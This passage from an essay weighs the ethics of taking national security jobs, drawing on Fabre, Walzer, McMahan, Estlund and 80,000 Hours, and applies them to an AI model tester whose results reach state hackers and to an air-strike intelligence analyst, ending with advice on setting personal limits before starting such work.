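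Cécile Fabre, a philosopher at Oxford, defends some espionage in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022). According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that states may spy only to prevent violations of people's fundamental rights, or the risk of such violations, and only when spying is necessary, likely to work, and proportionate. Spying that meets these conditions can be a duty. Her argument covers gathering and protecting secrets, not covert operations such as coups.

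Fabre holds that everyone has these rights, wherever they live. A reviewer for the CIA's own journal, who admired the book, noted that this seems to conflict with the "us-versus-them" nature of intelligence work. In her view, an agency may steal plans for an invasion but not a rival's trade secrets just to make its own companies richer. Fabre is also sceptical of mass surveillance.

Fabre's account treats the two sides of a conflict differently. If a country is planning an unjust attack, its agents may not spy on the victim's cyber facilities to destroy them. But they may, and perhaps must, spy to find out whether a facility is civilian, so that they don't attack it by mistake. Fabre calls this a "second best" justification, and the agents are still morally tainted because they serve an unjust cause.

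But officials can stretch the idea of protection. Fabre includes a community's basic way of life in its security, and the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews recalls that many Australians once saw the White Australia policy, a racist restriction on immigration, as fundamental to their way of life. The reviewer also worries that a career of lying and betraying people corrupts whole groups of agents, whose secrecy then hides the corruption. Fabre acknowledges that the work may corrupt individual agents and that much of what agencies do may fail her test.

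An analyst often can't tell what her superiors will do with her findings. Fabre argues that the analyst may go ahead if, in her best professional judgement, holding back risks more harm than going ahead and possibly serving a wrongful aim. Of these theories, Fabre's gives an intelligence applicant the most practical help, because the applicant can apply it to one task at a time. Under Fabre's theory, tracking a group that plans to poison a city's water is clearly permissible, but studying a friendly country's AI regulations because they threaten American "strategic competitiveness" is not, unless somebody's rights are at stake.

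### Dirty hands

The German sociologist Max Weber told students in Munich in 1919 that politics works through force, so anyone who enters it must answer for the foreseeable results of what he does. He contrasted this with doing what one thinks is right and leaving the results to God. But Weber also admired the politician who fully feels his responsibility for the results and still, at some point, refuses to go further.

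Walzer developed the idea of dirty hands in 1973. In his example, a newly elected leader learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital. The leader orders his men to torture a captured rebel who probably knows where the bombs are. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order but still does a serious wrong and should feel guilty. A leader who felt no guilt would be worse, and one who refused to give the order would fail the people in the buildings.

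Some philosophers see a contradiction here, because a leader who was right to give the order has nothing to feel guilty about. But someone who breaks a promise to save a life still owes an apology, and a tortured prisoner has a far stronger complaint. Reviewers disagree about how much Fabre relies on the idea that the right act can still wrong someone. The CIA reviewer thinks she relies on it heavily, while the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says she finds it relevant only to some kinds of espionage.

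More seriously, people use such examples to justify real torture. Many officials in the CIA's detention programme thought they were in the situation Walzer describes, but the Senate committee found no case in which coercion had stopped an imminent attack. Guilt also does a leader little harm, and Walzer himself admitted that there is usually nobody to punish him.

Dirty hands is a theory about people who hold power and have to choose for others. A newly hired tester hasn't been elected, and she can almost always turn the job down without leaving anyone to die, so she can't use the theory as permission. But if she takes part in an operation that kills bystanders, the theory explains why she should support an honest inquiry and compensation for their families, even if the operation was justified.

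### 80,000 Hours on harmful jobs

In 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, the organisation tells readers not to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even if they expect it to do more good overall. It gives several reasons:

- The work may violate people's rights.
- It may cause hidden harm, for example by damaging the worker's character or making such jobs more respectable.
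- People overestimate the good they will do, especially when the estimate is very high.
- Moral theories that forbid the work may be correct. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, only about 24% accepted or leaned towards the view that consequences alone decide what is right.
- A similar job often exists that does less harm.

The rule has exceptions, because every career harms someone and some emergencies justify serious harm. 80,000 Hours recommends going through these steps:

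1. Ask whether the total benefits exceed the total harms, including the hidden ones. If not, refuse.
2. Ask whether you are highly confident that the benefits are about 100 times as large as the harms, counting only what wouldn't happen without you. If so, they plausibly outweigh other moral objections. The article suggests anything from 10 to 1,000 times, depending on the reader's moral views.
3. If the benefits are larger but not that much larger, ask whether you would harm people as a means to your end, whether they haven't consented, whether the job exploits anyone, and whether it is unjust. If the answer to any of these is yes, it is probably best to refuse.

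According to the article, a much smaller margin, perhaps two to five times, may be enough if the harm is only a side effect. This is hard to reconcile with the third step, the question about consent. Foreigners almost never consent to another country's security work, so that step would rule out nearly any job that predictably harms some of them, including many that the rule about side effects would permit.

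80,000 Hours lists weapons development among the jobs its analysis might rule out, but it also recommends national security work to some readers. These positions don't flatly contradict each other, because it treats national security as a field where exceptions may apply. It says that someone who makes enough progress on the risks from AI may be in an "outweighing" situation, but warns that such work may come at another country's expense.

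People who fear a global catastrophe can make the exception cover almost anything. If a job reduces the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average. A 100-to-one rule would then let the worker cause 80 deaths. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million effect, and the person making the estimate usually wants the job. The requirement of high confidence therefore has to be the main limit on the exception. An applicant should count benefits she has evidence for, such as dangerous flaws that earlier testers found and companies repaired, and leave out tiny changes in the odds of human extinction. If 80,000 Hours applied its own test in this way, it could recommend particular security jobs to particular people, but not the field as a whole.

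*Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, proposes a simpler rule, which is to avoid work that is illegal or would be if the public knew what it really involved. A commenter thought 80,000 Hours' advice was stricter. The rule would have advised against working on the NSA's phone records programme, but it gives little protection to foreigners, because they aren't part of the public that makes the laws.

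### The reversal test

An American engineer might go through all of this and decide that her job passes. To check that she isn't just favouring her own side, she can write down her reasons, swap the countries, and ask whether the same reasons would justify an equally sincere researcher in China or Russia doing the same work. McMahan similarly asks why any soldier should assume that his own government isn't misleading him, when everyone knows that governments mislead people into fighting unjust wars.

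Suppose an American engineer builds an attack tool because China is building one. A Chinese engineer could give the same reason, and if both act on it, they get the arms race that both wanted to avoid. Either engineer could also claim to be more careful than a replacement would be, and a Chinese engineer may favour Chinese people for the same reasons as an American may favour Americans. But some reasons remain good when engineers in both countries act on them. If the American wants to stop criminals from shutting down hospitals, she should be glad for an engineer in Shanghai to do the same.

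The test shows that sincerity and loyalty can't justify work that is wrong when the other side does it, so the justification has to come from some difference that an outsider could check. The test leaves open whether some governments are better than others.

The clearest difference between permissible and impermissible work is a just cause. An engineer who helps Ukraine shoot down missiles and one who helps Russia's missiles get through may be equally sincere, but Russia invaded Ukraine. But governments nearly always claim to be defending someone, as Russia did when it said it was protecting people in eastern Ukraine. In peacetime, there may be no invasion to point to, as with much of the work in the rivalry between America and China.

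Many Americans would appeal instead to their government's legitimacy. Voters can remove it, and on Estlund's view open debate makes a government more likely to recognize that a war is unjust. McMahan's example of the stateless voters shows the limits of this argument, because foreigners have no say in the election. America's elected government also helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected president. A Chinese official who prevents a nuclear accident does something just as good as an American who prevents one.

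Oversight may also differ between states. Anthropic could sue the American government and win in one court, which no Chinese company could expect to do. But the oversight has to cover the worker's own programme. Lawyers, inspectors and congressional committees oversaw the CIA, and it still gave false information about its prisons.

Finally, the work may be permissible if it is defensive. Forge denies that any weapon is defensive, and even an effective defense can free a country to attack. The best candidate for defensive work is therefore a software patch that a country and its rival can both install.

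None of these differences is enough alone. A democracy can start an unjust war, and a dictatorship can be the victim of one. The differences are more convincing together, and the applicant should be able to say what evidence would show that each had disappeared.

### Where the positions agree

People who disagree about the theory can still agree about many jobs.

| Condition | Who supports it | Who disputes it |
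|---|---|---|
| The work helps to prevent grave wrongs, not just to gain an advantage | McMahan, Fabre | Estlund would accept an honest mistake about this |
| Harm to outsiders is necessary and proportionate | McMahan, Fabre | Estlund allows the government a margin of error |
| The worker refuses orders to torture | Estlund, Fabre | Walzer thinks a leader may sometimes have to give one |
| Someone independent checks the work | Estlund, Fabre | McMahan denies that a good process can make fighting an unjust war permissible |
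| The worker can object and leave | McMahan, Estlund | They disagree about what she should do when in doubt |
| The work doesn't include designing weapons | Forge | Galliott thinks careful people should sometimes design them |

The disagreement about doubt matters most for someone choosing a job. McMahan's argument is strongest where a worker's contribution leads directly to a killing, because the difference between killing and failing to save is clearest there. Estlund's is more persuasive when the work has many uses and several later decisions stand between it and any harm, since an organisation would collapse if everyone demanded proof that each use was just. So the more directly a job contributes to killing, the more evidence an applicant should want that the cause is just.

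### Testing models when attackers use the results

The engineer who tests models at a government institute does work that is only indirectly connected to any killing, even though her state's hackers also see her results. Forge's argument doesn't necessarily rule out measuring a model's abilities. Fabre's theory would permit the hackers to use the results to uncover plans for an attack, but it doesn't cover sabotage, which would need the same kind of justification as an act of war.

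On the earlier assumptions about replacement, the tester's work prevents about 16 deaths. Suppose she also expects it to add two deaths abroad, as side effects of operations against legitimate targets. The benefits are then eight times the harms, which is enough under 80,000 Hours' looser standard for side effects but far short of 100 times. If she expected eight deaths abroad, the benefits would be only twice the harms and the case would be marginal. If the hackers planned to shut down a foreign hospital, eight times wouldn't be enough, because they would be using the patients' suffering as a means.

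What she hands over also matters. A report that a model broke into a test network helps the hackers choose a model, but the working code gives them a tool. She should therefore ask who keeps the code and whether anyone can use it outside the laboratory.

She may accept the job if manufacturers reliably hear about the flaws, if the state's known cyber operations mostly serve to prevent serious wrongs, and if someone outside the cyber command can check how it uses her results. A tester in Beijing may accept on the same conditions, though he will find it harder to get evidence about the last two. Either of them who can't get straight answers should look for work whose results go only to people who repair software.

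### Analysing intelligence for air strikes

An analyst who checks whether a building is still a military base is much closer to the killing. In a just war of defence, her work can help to secure victory and keep civilians alive. Fabre argues that when leaders needlessly fail to gather intelligence, they wrong both the civilians their drone operators then kill and the operators themselves. The school in Minab shows what can happen when a military relies on old records, but also that a careful analyst can do little if nobody reads her notes.

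In an unjust war, correctly identifying a barracks doesn't make her work permissible, because the soldiers inside are defending their country and, on McMahan's view, have done nothing to lose their right to life. Estlund would let her continue if her government had made an honest and reasonable mistake about whether the war was just. Because her findings lead so directly to deaths, she should follow McMahan and stop unless she has good evidence that the cause is just.

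Fabre's "second best" justification leaves one possible exception. An analyst on the unjust side could do good by finding schools and hospitals and taking them off the target list. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that governments intent on serious wrongs will often restrain themselves in this way. An ordinary analyst also can't do only this part of the work, because checking whether a building is a school may confirm that it is a barracks. She would need a job that let her remove targets but never add or confirm them.

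### When the government changes

A job that was permissible when she took it may stop being so, even if her own tasks stay the same.

| What the government does | Tester | Strike analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Fights off an invasion, shares software flaws with manufacturers and investigates civilian deaths | May work | May work |
| Starts to hide flaws in hospital software so that its hackers can use them abroad | Should object, and leave if it continues | May stay if her own work is unaffected |
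| Stops investigating civilian deaths | May stay if her results don't support strikes | Should refuse to confirm targets, and leave if nothing changes |
| Starts a war of aggression | May stay only if her results go solely to people who repair software | Should leave, unless she can only remove targets |

These verdicts apply in any country. If China invaded Taiwan without a just cause, an analyst in Beijing who chose targets in Taiwan should try to leave the job, and so should an American analyst whose government invaded a peaceful neighbour. The Chinese analyst might face prison for quitting, which would reduce his blame for staying but wouldn't make the strikes right.

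### Limits to set before starting

A worker should decide in advance which orders she will refuse and which events will make her leave, because people get used to an institution once they join it. She needs limits that she could see the agency cross. A resolution to leave if the agency "becomes unethical" is too vague, and one about secret uses of her work doesn't help if she will never hear of them.

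The tester might refuse to adapt an attack to a particular foreign target or to sign a report that leaves out a failed test. She could also leave if the maker of some hospital software still hasn't heard about a serious flaw 90 days after she reported it. The analyst might refuse to confirm any building without a recent image, and resign if commanders set her a quota of targets or if her government attacks a country that threatened nobody.

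Some limits should depend on the evidence. For example, the analyst might accept an older image if troops are under fire from the building, but she should write that exception down too, so that she doesn't invent a new one under pressure. Other limits should be absolute, such as a refusal to help with torture, because an official who wants her help can always claim there is an emergency.

She also needs to be able to leave if the work crosses her limits. Before starting, she should save enough to live on for several months and find out how much notice she must give and whether she would have to repay a bonus or training costs if she left. If she wants to be free to refuse a particular war, she should choose a civilian post over a military one, because a soldier usually can't resign when the war begins.
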